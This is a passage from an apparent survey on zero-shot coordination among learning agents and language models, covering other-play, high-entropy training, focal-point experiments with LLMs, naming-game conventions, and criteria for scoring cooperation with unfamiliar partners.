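A developer can get around this by ordering the choices and hiding the first agent's choice from the second, but the result can still be poor. In the ten-lever game, the second agent would assume that its partner pulls all ten levers equally often. Each of the nine levers with a reward of 1 then has an expected reward of 0.1, and the distinctive lever has 0.09, so the second agent picks at random among the nine. The first agent's best reply is to do the same, so the strangers' expected reward is again 1/9,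 compared with 0.9 under other-play.

### Learning the symmetries

Muglich and colleagues keep the objective of other-play but learn the relabellings from experience, and they accept a wider class of them. An *expected return symmetry* is a relabelling that turns every optimal self-play policy into another optimal self-play policy, whether or not it preserves the rules of the game. Suppose two agents earn 1 immediately if both choose action 0, and earn 1 a step later if both choose action 1. Swapping the two actions changes the course of the game, so it isn't a symmetry in the sense above. But the two conventions are worth the same, and agents that follow different ones fail to coordinate, just as they would with two identical levers. The definition covers only policies that keep exploring, because otherwise a relabelling could do anything in situations the policies never reach.

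Other-play depends on the size of the class of relabellings it uses. If the class contains only the relabelling that changes nothing, other-play is the same as self-play. If it contains every possible rearrangement of policies, agents prepare for partners who play at random. Expected return symmetries fall between these extremes and prepare an agent for partners who are good at the game but use different conventions.

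To find relabellings that preserve scores in Hanabi, each developer trained six policies and picked 64 random pairs of actions to swap. For each swap, a neural network learned to relabel the observations so that the policies kept their scores. The developer then ran other-play with the 11 relabellings that preserved the scores best.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with other-play on all 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
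| PPO with other-play on 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The learned symmetries did much better than the exact ones, even though the developers who used them started with no knowledge of Hanabi's symmetries. The method depends on the policies that the search starts from. It also doesn't settle whether agents should repeat or switch in the two-lever game, because it still considers only relabellings of actions and observations.

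### High-entropy training

Forkel and colleagues use the strong entropy bonus that removed the worse peak in the game paying 2 or 1, so they don't need to list symmetries or search for them. They prove that every Dec-POMDP has a threshold for the bonus's weight above which gradient learning reaches the same joint policy from every starting point, and that this policy treats symmetrical options alike. After training, each agent switches to always taking its most likely action.

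The proof covers policies with a separate entry for every history, and learning that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version also covered finite steps with noisy estimates. Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part after finding an error in it, but they still expect it to be true. The theorem holds if the bonus encourages randomness only in the current action, as in standard PPO, but it can fail if agents also count future randomness as a reward. For example, suppose that agents who coordinate on either of two tied conventions get an extra round with ten meaningless actions. They can collect more entropy in that round, so a larger bonus strengthens their incentive to commit to one of the conventions.

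The cross-play score of 24.45 in two-player Hanabi was a record. Off-belief learning scored 24.30, and its training runs took more than 240 hours, compared with more than 40 for the method that set the record.

A variant of Cat and Dog shows where it breaks down. Removing the barrier now costs 3, and Bob gets 1 for declining to guess, so the best plan for strangers is worth 7. With a bonus weight of 8.3, Bob acts so randomly that he guesses correctly only about 70% of the time even when he can see the pet, and he earns about 6.6 on average. After the cost of 3, removing the barrier is worth about 3.6 to Alice during training, still more than the 1 she gets for ending the game, so she learns to prefer it. Once both agents take their most likely actions, they earn the full 7.

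If removing the barrier instead subtracts 8 from the reward, the best plan for strangers yields 2. But during training Alice's expected reward from that plan is 6.6 − 8 = −1.4, so she learns to end the game for 1. Forkel and colleagues found no entropy weight that led to the better plan, because the agents invented codes at weights below the threshold and Alice ended the game at weights above it. High-entropy training therefore relies on good plans still beating the alternatives when every agent acts partly at random.

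### Settling on a target during the game

Some games have no distinctive option for agents to coordinate on. In the Card Alignment Game, from *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, two agents have seven steps to deliberate before each privately chooses one of five cards, and they must choose the same one. During other-play training, each agent sees the cards in its own order and colours. Other-play agents scored 0.2, no better than chance, even with their training partners, because the method ruled out every fixed preference for a card without teaching them another way to coordinate. High-entropy agents also scored at chance with strangers at every entropy-bonus weight tested.

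The October 2026 study adds a signal to other-play. Each agent's neural network produces a map of where in the image it is focusing, and its partner receives that map at the next step, translated into the partner's view. An extra training term rewards each agent for focusing on objects that its partner is about to focus on. Agents trained this way gradually converged on one card. They scored 0.872 with their own partners and 0.823 with strangers. Removing any one of the shared maps, the extra training term or the reshuffling reduced the score with strangers to chance.

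The comparison in this game is uneven, though, because the other agents observe only their own view of the cards and whether it is time to choose. Without information about the partner or usable labels, no learning rule could have beaten chance.

The other two tests are more informative because the agents can watch each other act. In a foraging task where two agents have to load each apple together, the new method scored 0.446 in cross-play, against 0.229 for ordinary PPO. In an OvercookedV2 kitchen where only one cook knows the recipe, the cross-play scores were 132 for the new method, 125 for high-entropy training, 117 for other-play and 104 for ordinary PPO. The new method's advantage over high-entropy training is small relative to the variation between runs.

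The method assumes that a program can identify the relevant objects during training, and that strangers' agents will expose their attention maps in a form others can read. Strangers would therefore have to agree on much more than a training objective. The study also did not include human partners.

### Training with many different partners

A developer can also prepare an agent without any agreement, by training it with a large and varied set of partners. The agent learns a best response to the whole set. This helps only if the game gives the agent time to work out which partner it has met.

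In the ten-lever game, an agent has no time to learn which lever its partner will pull. Treutlein and colleagues point out that if the training partners come from self-play, the best response is to pick among the nine levers worth 1, which earns 1/9 on average. The lever worth 0.9 would earn nothing, because none of these partners ever pulls it. That lever is a good choice only if the partner's developer has reasoned the same way, and training with more varied self-play partners doesn't ensure that.

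If the game is repeated and the agent can see what its partner did, training with varied partners becomes useful. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that has only driven among people who keep to the left. It may do badly among people who keep to the right, although their behaviour is just a mirror image. The paper's remedy is to relabel the training partners at random, so that even a few partners expose the agent to many conventions and it learns to recognise and follow them. In Hanabi, this raised scores with unfamiliar teammates by up to 17%. Other-play uses the same relabelling for a different purpose, to stop conventions from forming.

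Other results are less encouraging. Before developing other-play, Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents together, but this did not produce high cross-play scores in Hanabi. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also report that adding more diverse partners often fails to prepare agents for new ones. They instead block some of the game's states during training, which creates many altered versions of the game and exposes the agent to a wide range of imperfect partners. They report better coordination with unseen partners, including people.

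The two approaches call for different tests. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) distinguishes cross-play between separate runs of one algorithm from cross-play between different algorithms. A shared learning rule can be expected to produce compatible policies only in the first case. An other-play agent that scores 21.77 with other runs of its own method can score 8.55 with an agent that imitates people, who have not agreed to use other-play.

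### What compatibility costs

Rules that protect agents from unfamiliar conventions can also stop them from using good ones. In Cat and Dog, partners who share a code earn 10, while the safe plan earns 5. Suppose Bob shares Alice's code with probability c and otherwise uses the opposite one. Signalling then earns an average of 10c − 10(1 − c) = 20c − 10, which is more than 5 if c is above 3/4. In the lever game, two agents who both aim for a lever worth 1 do better than two who both pull the 0.9 lever only if they match more than 90% of the time. A company that deploys its own agents together can easily meet either threshold, and training them for strangers would reduce the reward they earn.

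The loss varies widely between games and methods. In Hanabi, first-level off-belief learning loses about three points in self-play, but the fourth level recovers nearly all of them, and high-entropy training with two players loses almost nothing. In OvercookedV2, expected return symmetries lowered agents' scores with their own partners far more than they raised scores with strangers.

Other-play also discards labels that strangers could have used. If the ten levers carried numbers that both agents could read, both could pull the lowest-numbered lever that pays 1 and earn the full reward. Other-play treats those numbers as meaningless, so its agents earn only 0.9.

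## Coordination by shared meaning in people and language models

People who have to match a stranger's choice rely heavily on the labels that other-play discards. Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they name the same one. If they chose at random, they would win one time in a hundred. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues note in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) that people often converge on 1, 50 or 100 instead.

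### Focal points and precedents

The economist Thomas Schelling called such answers *focal points*, meaning options that stand out for reasons not contained in the payoffs. In the reward table for the number game, all hundred matches earn the same reward, and any reshuffling of the numbers is a symmetry. But people know that 1 comes first, that 100 comes last and that 50 is about halfway. This knowledge helps them coordinate only if each player expects the same option to stand out to the other, so a player should not choose 37 just because it is their lucky number.

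Drawing on earlier work, Aharon and colleagues list four properties that make an option stand out. It may be the only one with some feature, the only one without it, the one in the middle, or the largest or smallest. These properties can favour different options. For example, 50 may stand out as the middle number, and 1 or 100 as the smallest or largest. Two players who both look for a focal point can therefore still choose different options.

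The philosopher David Lewis explained how such choices can last in *Convention* (1969). *Evolution of language* describes a convention as a pattern of behaviour "to which everyone conforms, and expects others to conform". Lewis added that people want to conform as long as the others do, and that a different pattern would have served them too. Driving on the right is an example. On this account, history can make an option stand out, just as a label can. If two friends once found each other at the station by luck, they will both try the station next time.

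Lewis used the same idea to explain how words get their meanings. *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* outlines the simplest version of Lewis's signalling game, in which a speaker sends a signal about the state of the world, a hearer acts on it, and both earn a reward if the action is right. The Cat and Dog game adds some safe alternatives to a game of this kind.

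### An experiment in Amsterdam and Nottingham

The economists Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested focal points in an experiment published in 2010, and Aharon and colleagues report the results. About 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham answered 14 multiple-choice questions in each city, under three instructions. Under "pick", they simply chose an option; under "guess", they guessed what another participant would choose; and under "coordinate", they tried to choose the same option as a partner.

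If mⱼ of n people choose option j, the probability that two people drawn at random match is

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1).

Multiplying this by the number of options gives a normalised index, which is about 1 when people choose at random. In Nottingham the average index was 1.20 for "pick", 1.98 for "guess" and 2.18 for "coordinate". In Amsterdam it was 1.12, 1.27 and 1.85.

In one Nottingham question, people chose among champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy and nothing. Pairs matched 29% of the time when they picked for themselves and 87% when they tried to match, mostly by choosing money. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, the match rate rose from 24% to 58%, and most people who were trying to match chose Florida. The same people saw the same options both times, so shared taste can't explain the rise. They must have set aside their own preferences and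 considered what a partner would expect.

### What language models find obvious

A conventional learning agent may see only that action 3 is available, whereas a language model reads that action 3 is "win money". Different models have also trained on much of the same text, so the same options may stand out to them. This could help two models coordinate because each might reason about what its partner will find obvious, as the people in Nottingham seem to have done, or simply because they might share the same habits. The three instructions help to distinguish these two explanations.

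Aharon and colleagues gave the same questions to more than 20 models, asking each question 90 times across three orderings of the answers. Their main analysis covers open-weight models from 2024 and 2025: three versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, two Qwen models with 72 billion, and OpenAI's two GPT-oss models. The table shows the normalised index for the Llama and Qwen models.

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
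|---|---|---|---|
| **People, Amsterdam** | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| **Llama, Amsterdam** | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| **Qwen, Amsterdam** | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| **People, Nottingham** | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| **Llama, Nottingham** | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| **Qwen, Nottingham** | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

The models' answers match almost as often when they have no partner as when they are trying to match a partner, so most of their agreement seems to come from shared habits. On the prize question, they did slightly worse when told to coordinate (2.71) than when told to pick (2.80).

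Pooling all seven models lowers the agreement, and people then clearly outperform them on "guess" and "coordinate" in Nottingham. (The paper is inconsistent about single families there. Its averages put Llama ahead of people, while its text says that people still did better.)

Models can also agree on an option that people would not choose. In the question about places, Aharon and colleagues urged the models to choose the option most unlike the others. Nearly all of them chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and under "pick" they matched 99% of the time. A person who chose Florida would never have matched them. Mixing human answers with those of GPT-oss-120B lowered the "coordinate" index in Nottingham by 0.87 compared with people alone.

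The most effective remedy was to tell the models that they and their partner were both from Nottingham. This reduced the loss from mixing in human answers to 0.49, and the equivalent prompt for Amsterdam reduced it from 0.54 to 0.09. The Nottingham prompt also raised the index for a question about times of the week to 4.74 out of 5, because the models nearly always chose Saturday night, as people did. But local knowledge can also lead models away from the answers people choose. When asked to choose a year, people tended to favour 2000, while GPT-oss-120B, when it had this prompt and reasoned at length, often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year.

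### Two opposite "natural" codes

Hayler and colleagues tested more recent models on harder coordination problems. Their November 2026 study covers nine small games and two kinds of agent. A *text agent* reads the rules, its role and what has happened so far, then names an action. A *code agent* reads the rules and writes a program that plays every role. In the prompts, the researchers told the agents that they would face independently developed partners and should maximise their score with those partners.

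The code agents were Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, all released in late 2025. Text agents cost more to run, so only Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 played all nine games as text agents, each with a copy of itself. Text agents from different developers played together mainly in Cat and Dog, where Alice can use a light to tell Bob which animal it is for free, or pay 5 to let him see it.

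In one such game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. In its written reasoning, Gemini noted that neither code was better, then chose "on" for cat because an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 reasoned that "on" naturally meant dog, as a kind of warning, and did not consider declining to guess. They lost 10, whereas paying to reveal the animal would have earned them 5.

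Gemini 3 Pro always used the same code, so it did well with copies of itself. Most models had no code stable enough to do this. Hayler and colleagues put each model in the same position 100 times and found that, when playing Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light no matter which animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually followed the best plan for strangers, which is for Alice to give up some reward to reveal the animal and for Bob not to guess from the light alone.

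Rewording the game without changing its payoffs also changed how the models played. When the signals became a red light and a blue light, the GPT models revealed the animal more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think revealed it less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B even more likely to end it for the small safe reward. Two agents that read the same website in different languages could therefore play the same game differently.

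Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy did not help, although it should have, since a model with a settled view of the natural code could then rely on its partner to use the same one. GPT-5.2 went from revealing the animal about 75% of the time to about 5%, and as Alice it now turned the light on for both animals. The two small models that had found the best plan also began to abandon it. The models behaved as if an obvious code existed but did not consistently use one.

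### Copies of one model and different models

The code agents allow a cleaner comparison because one model can write several programs independently. Hayler and colleagues had each model write six programs. The table shows average scores in Cat and Dog when both roles come from one program, from two programs by the same model, and from programs by different models.

| | One program | Same model, two programs | Different models |
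|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| **Average** | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Each figure in the middle column comes from only three pairs of programs, so the differences between models in that column are rough estimates. Still, the average falls steeply from left to right, and the results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro show that near-perfect agreement between runs of one model does not predict its agreement with other models.

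Most of the programs derived their code from an ordering of the words. Some listed cat before dog and "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat. Others treated the light as a binary digit, with "off" as 0, so "off" meant cat. Alphabetical order is no more reliable across languages, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Shared meaning worked well when the labels had only one obvious order. In a card game called Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C, and the second player sees that action before responding. In one version, the first player can show its card by playing A for one card and C for the other. Either assignment earns 10, while a safe plan that starts with B earns 8. Programs from different models averaged 9.53 because nearly all used A for card 1 and C for card 2. Methods that ignore the labels, such as off-belief learning and other-play,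 would choose the safe plan and earn 8.

The original version of the game has different payoffs, and only the opposite code, A for card 2 and C for card 1, always earns 10. Some programs followed the payoffs and others followed the alphabet, so the average score between different models fell to 6.48. The same conflict appeared in a game where one lever paid 1.01, the highest reward, and another was marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever that paid the most, but all six programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow. A label therefore helps strangers coordinate when it breaks a tie, but it can hurt them when the payoffs already favour another choice.

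Text agents used meaning better than code agents did. In one game, a player hints at a card in its partner's hand by showing a card from its own, and sometimes no card it holds resembles the target. The partner can then reason that the hinter would have shown a closer match if it had meant one of the other cards. Text agents did about as well as people at this, while code agents resorted to sorting the cards.

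Reading the rules also helped the models avoid some of the poor solutions where gradient learners get stuck. In a game where two agents gain only if both change their behaviour, standard learning methods usually stop at the worse equilibrium, but several code agents wrote the better plan directly.

### More capable models and longer reasoning

Longer reasoning helped some models coordinate in Cat and Dog and hurt others. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 with low reasoning effort and 0.86 with high effort, because the longer it reasoned, the more often it concluded that its partner shared its code. Aharon and colleagues found something similar in GPT-oss-120B, which often ended its longer arguments by choosing the first option from a randomly ordered list.

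Hayler and colleagues also tested three frontier models from 2026. The table shows how often each one, as Alice, paid to reveal the animal.

| Reasoning effort | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| **Grok 4.5** | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More effort helped all three, but GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the animal far less often than the older GPT-5.2, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-14B. A model's general ability therefore poorly predicts how it will treat a stranger in this game. Newer models may do better or worse, so developers would have to test each one.

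### A shared page of principles

Hayler and colleagues' remedy follows zero-shot coordination, but the developers agree on a short text rather than a learning rule. Each developer adds this text, called a *coordination-friendly definition*, to their agent's prompt. It instructs the agent to reject any plan that relies on a signalling code when another code would work equally well, or on a division of roles that could just as well be reversed.

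The principles worked almost perfectly in Cat and Dog. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played the game in all 16 ordered pairings, five times each. They averaged 3.3 without the principles, and 4.3 when their prompts instead contained examples of good coordination from three other games. With the principles, every pairing earned exactly 5. Among code agents, the average for pairings of different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46 with the principles.

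The results were less consistent in other games. The next table shows average scores for text agents paired with copies of themselves.

| | Grok 4.1 Fast, without | Grok 4.1 Fast, with | GPT-5.2, without | GPT-5.2, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cat and Dog** | −0.75 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| **Matching on a grid** | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| **Tiny Hanabi, one best code** | 7.38 | 8.22 | 8.92 | 7.64 |
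| **Tiny Hanabi, two tied codes** | 7.80 | 7.78 | 7.88 | 7.20 |
| **Signalling over ten rounds** | 95.80 | 50.00 | 82.71 | 50.00 |

The last row shows how the principles can make agents too cautious. The agents play a game much like Cat and Dog ten times in a row. If they try a code once and it works, they can rely on it from then on, as Lewis's account of precedent suggests, and earn close to 100. With the principles in their prompts, both models gave up some reward in every round to reveal the answer, and earned 50. Hayler and colleagues count a game as a failure only if the agents earn 49.5 or less, so by that measure the principles were an improvement, even though they reduced Grok 4.1 Fast's reward by almost half.

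A similar problem arose in a game where two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. With the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer collapses, and its average score rose from −150 to −16. But its failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, because the principles forbid any arbitrary way of deciding who goes first, so the agents often waited for each other.

The principles also discouraged code agents from using labels that had been helping them. In the version of Tiny Hanabi with two tied codes, the average score between different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10, less than the safe plan would have earned.

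Hayler and colleagues argue that too much caution is better than too much confidence. This is true in Cat and Dog, where the penalty for a clash is 10, but it is harder to defend when partners meet repeatedly and can repair an early mistake.

They also had a program search for a better text by repeatedly rewriting the principles and keeping versions that improved Grok 4.1 Fast's programs in Cat and Dog and the bridge game. The winning text was about two-thirds shorter and advised agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible readings by the partner. It worked better than the hand-written text when Grok 4.1 Fast played as a text agent, and it modestly improved play between programs from different models. But in a small version of Hanabi, neither text raised the scores of text agents. Most failures there came from one player assuming a convention that the other didn't share.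 For example, a player might assume that a hinted card is always meant to be played, as many human players do, when the partner who gave the hint wasn't using that rule.

### When identical reasoning is enough

In an August 2026 study, Sinishaw and colleagues reached a more favourable result for copies of one model, after telling each model that the other players were copies of it. On their scale, 0 is the reward at the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best possible joint reward. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. Most of the open-weight models, which had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, also scored above 0 when both players had to match.

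The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In a matching game, two copies succeed if they reason in the same way, because the same reasoning leads to the same action. In Cat and Dog, Alice has to turn an animal into a signal and Bob has to turn the signal back into an animal, and a model may approach these tasks differently even when it faces a copy of itself. The payoffs also differ. Sinishaw and colleagues used uneven numbers to avoid ties, so their matching games probably had a best outcome that both copies could read from the table, whereas the two codes in Cat and Dog have equal payoffs.

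Aharon and colleagues' questions fall in between. They are matching games with tied payoffs, so only the meaning of the options can break the tie, and models from the same family share more of that meaning than models from different families. All three studies are consistent with the view that current models coordinate well when following the same habit leads them to match.

Coordination is harder in larger groups, even when every member is the same model. When Sinishaw and colleagues put the open-weight models into two teams of two or three agents, the best two models scored only 0.13 in the matching games with two actions, and both scored slightly below 0 with three actions. They left the two commercial models out of the team games because of the cost.

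### Conventions that form through play

Agents that meet often enough can build a convention without starting from one. Researchers study this with the *naming game*, in which randomly paired members of a population each propose a name and try to match their partner's. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with 24 copies of one model. The agents used ten letters as names, and each remembered its last five meetings. A match added 100 points and a mismatch subtracted 50. The agents did not know that they belonged to a population.

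All four models tested, from 2023 and 2024, reached a convention that the whole population shared, three of them within 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents also agreed. When agents had two names to choose from, those that had matched their partner in their first meeting repeated the name 99% of the time, and those that had failed to match switched 97% of the time.

The agents' preferences helped determine which name won. When the whole alphabet was available, the agents always settled on A, which most of them had favoured from the start. Other preferences appeared only during play. When offered only Q and M, the agents chose each about half the time at first, but by the third meeting they leaned towards M. After one sequence of two failed matches, they chose M 85% of the time, but after the same sequence with Q and M swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing a single agent with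 no history would not reveal this bias.

The bias also affected how hard a convention was to change. Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, which always used the other name, and measured how many it took to convert the rest. In one model, a single committed agent among 48 was enough to overturn the less favoured name. In another, committed agents had to make up 67% of the population to overturn the favoured name. In human experiments, the tipping point was between 21% and 25%.

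Critics objected that the models might be reproducing naming-game experiments they had read about in training. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answer that they set out to study how populations of models behave in a standard experiment, not whether conventions would arise under any conditions. This does not rule out memorisation, but a model could learn from a remembered experiment only that players tend to converge, not that this population should converge on M.

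In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) examined how the agents agree. Ten of 12 open-weight models usually formed a convention when every agent saw the ten names in the same order. When each agent saw them in a different order, seven of the eight models tested still agreed in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, and the eighth failed in one run out of three. Bin Tareaf concludes that the copies agree quickly mainly because they start with similar preferences among the names, and that they negotiate only when something disturbs those preferences.

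Small details of presentation could also determine whether a convention formed. The model Phi-3 formed a convention in 90% of runs when a sentence described each agent's persona, but in none when a table gave the same information. Llama 3.1 8B never formed one in the standard setup but always did when its persona was self-interested.

These populations contained copies of a single model. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed three models from one family, with eight agents of each, and filled each agent's memory with a meaningless label assigned to its model. The prompt included no reward and no request to agree. In all seven families tested, the population most often adopted the strongest model's label. With only two models, the stronger model's label won 67% of the time for GPT-5 and 81% for Claude.

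Minegishi and colleagues describe the process with an equation. If x_k is the average probability that an agent says label k, then

dx_k/dτ = x_k (w_k x_k − Σ w_l x_l²),

where τ measures time, the sum runs over all the labels, and w_k is the *assertion strength* of the model that started with label k. A model with a high w repeats the most common label in its memory more often than that label's share would suggest, so other agents' labels affect its choices less. For the Gemma 4 family, the fitted strengths were 3.44 for the largest model, 3.19 for the middle one and 2.52 for the smallest.

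This is the replicator equation for a matching game in which a match on label k has payoff w_k. So the population behaves as if matching on the stronger model's label were worth slightly more, although no one receives a payoff. If only the labels of the largest and smallest Gemma models were in use, the larger model's label would tend to spread whenever its share was above 2.52/(3.44 + 2.52), or 42%. The equation predicts the direction of change only roughly. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured changes, and chance decided many of the runs.

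The advantage mostly disappeared among models of similar size from different families. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs. Two separate populations with this mixture would therefore adopt the same model's label about 34% of the time, barely more than the one in three expected by chance. For the Gemma family, where the largest model won 78% of runs, the two populations would match at least 61% of the time. Agents within each population agree almost completely, but an agent that moved from one to the other could still follow the wrong convention.

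## What should count as success

Researchers use at least seven criteria for success, and the choice of criterion determines whether an agent that coordinates in one population but fails in another counts as successful. The criteria conflict even in the ten-lever game, where both agents must pull the same lever to get a reward, which is 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. An agent in this game could always pull one particular 1-point lever, such as lever 3, always pull the 0.9-point lever, or choose at random among the nine 1-point levers.

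Each policy is an equilibrium when both agents use it. If the partner always pulls lever 3, or always pulls the 0.9 lever, an agent earns nothing by pulling any other lever. If the partner picks at random among the nine, an agent earns 1/9 on average by pulling any of the nine and nothing by pulling the 0.9 lever.

### Scoring the team that trained together

The *distance from the team optimum* is

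J(π*) − J(π).

A team's distance from the optimal return, J(π*), is zero when no joint policy earns more. Researchers seldom know J(π*) outside small games, so they can rarely compute this distance. Even when they can, it measures only how well a team does with its original members. A team that always pulls lever 3 and a team that always pulls lever 7 both have a distance of zero, but they earn nothing if they swap members.

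The *Nash gap* is

maxᵢ max over πᵢ′ of [J(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − J(π)].

One can estimate this gap by retraining one agent at a time while the others stay fixed, and convergence theorems often bound it. For the learning rule behind their diffusion policies, Zhang and colleagues show that the average squared gap shrinks at least as fast as n/K, for n agents and K rounds of exact updates. But a gap of zero means only that no agent can improve the result alone. For example, two agents who both choose at random among the nine levers have a gap of zero but earn only 0.11 on average.

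The *self-play score*, J(π₁, π₂), is the reward the team gets if it stays together. Measuring it takes almost no extra work, because training already produces it. It is misleading when a partner changes, as it was in Hanabi.

### Scoring an agent with other partners

The *cross-play score* measures whether a learning rule leads separate learners to compatible policies. For K runs, it is Σ J(π₁⁽ⁱ⁾, π₂⁽ʲ⁾) / K(K − 1), summed over all pairs of different runs i and j. It doesn't cover partners who learned some other way. Agents that always pull the 0.9 lever score 0.9 in cross-play but 0 when paired with an agent that learned by self-play.

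The *expected reward over a population* is

J_P(π) = Σ P(σ) J(π, σ),

where P(σ) is the share of partners who follow policy σ. This is the usual objective in ad hoc teamwork. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for that field, gives every test partner the same weight, which it describes as common practice. The result holds only for the chosen mixture. Suppose a share w of partners pull the 0.9 lever and the rest spread evenly over the other nine. Pulling the 0.9 lever then earns 0.9w, and either of the other policies earns (1 − w)/9. The 0.9 lever is the best choice if w is above 11% and the worst if w is below it.

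The *worst-case reward*, min J(π, σ) over the partners σ, is a floor on what the policy π earns with any of them. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, recommend it where falling below some level is unacceptable, as in surgery. They also point out that training a policy for one fixed mixture of partners gives a guarantee only for that mixture, whereas a policy's floor holds under every mixture of the same partners. However, a single partner with whom no policy can do well can stop this criterion from distinguishing between policies. For example, if one partner never pulls a lever, every policy has a floor of zero.

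Villin and colleagues' second measure, worst-case *regret*, avoids this problem. It is the largest value of J(BR(σ), σ) − J(π, σ), where BR(σ) is a best response to σ. Nobody can earn anything with the partner who never pulls a lever, so that partner adds no regret. Optimizing the two measures can produce quite different policies. Against ten partners who each always pull a different lever, the policy with the highest worst-case return pulls the 0.9 lever 11% of the time. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret pulls it 1.1% of the time, because failing to match that partner loses slightly less reward than failing to match any other. *ROTATE* (2025), a training method based on worst-case regret, is limited to competent teammates, but these can still include a partner who plays well only with someone who knows its password.

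The *reward after adaptation*, J_k(π, σ), is the expected reward in round k with the same partner σ. Hammond and colleagues use a two-round lever game in which each agent sees its partner's first pull before the second round. An agent that copies this pull will match any partner who repeats it. But if the first pulls differ and both agents copy, they swap levers and fail to match again. The criterion also does not count what the agents lose before they adapt, which matters if they are two cars meeting at a junction.

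Here are the scores for the three policies. In the last row, the agent opens with its policy and then copies its partner.

| Criterion | Always lever 3 | Always the 0.9 lever | Random among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from team optimum (lower is better) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Nash gap (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-play score | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Cross-play score | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
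| Average over nine self-play partners | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Average if half the partners pull the 0.9 lever | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Worst of nine self-play partners | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Second round with a self-play partner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each self-play partner always pulls one 1-point lever, and no two partners pull the same one. The cross-play score in the first column assumes that each run settles on one of these levers at random. Each policy comes first on at least one criterion where their scores differ: lever 3 in self-play, the 0.9 lever in cross-play, and the random choice in the worst case.

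### Success with whom?

The table suggests that success depends on both a policy and the set of partners it is paired with. This also holds for the team criteria, which use the training partners as the set.

This claim would lose its force if a single policy were the best response to every partner, that is, if its worst-case regret were zero. Some tasks come close. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *ZSC-Eval* that the methods they compared performed similarly in two common Overcooked kitchens, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, and that even plain self-play did well. At the other extreme, no policy in the lever game has a worst-case regret below 0.89 against the ten partners with fixed levers. How much the choice of partners matters therefore depends on how much the best responses to good partners differ.

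One can test the claim by ranking the same methods with different partners. Wang and colleagues did this in Counter Circuit, a kitchen with more ways to divide the work. They compared plain self-play to four methods that train an agent with a population of partners. The last column gives the rank correlation with the results from human partners, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

| Test partners | HSP | FCP | MEP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation |
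|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Partners generated by ZSC-Eval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Programs that imitate people | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

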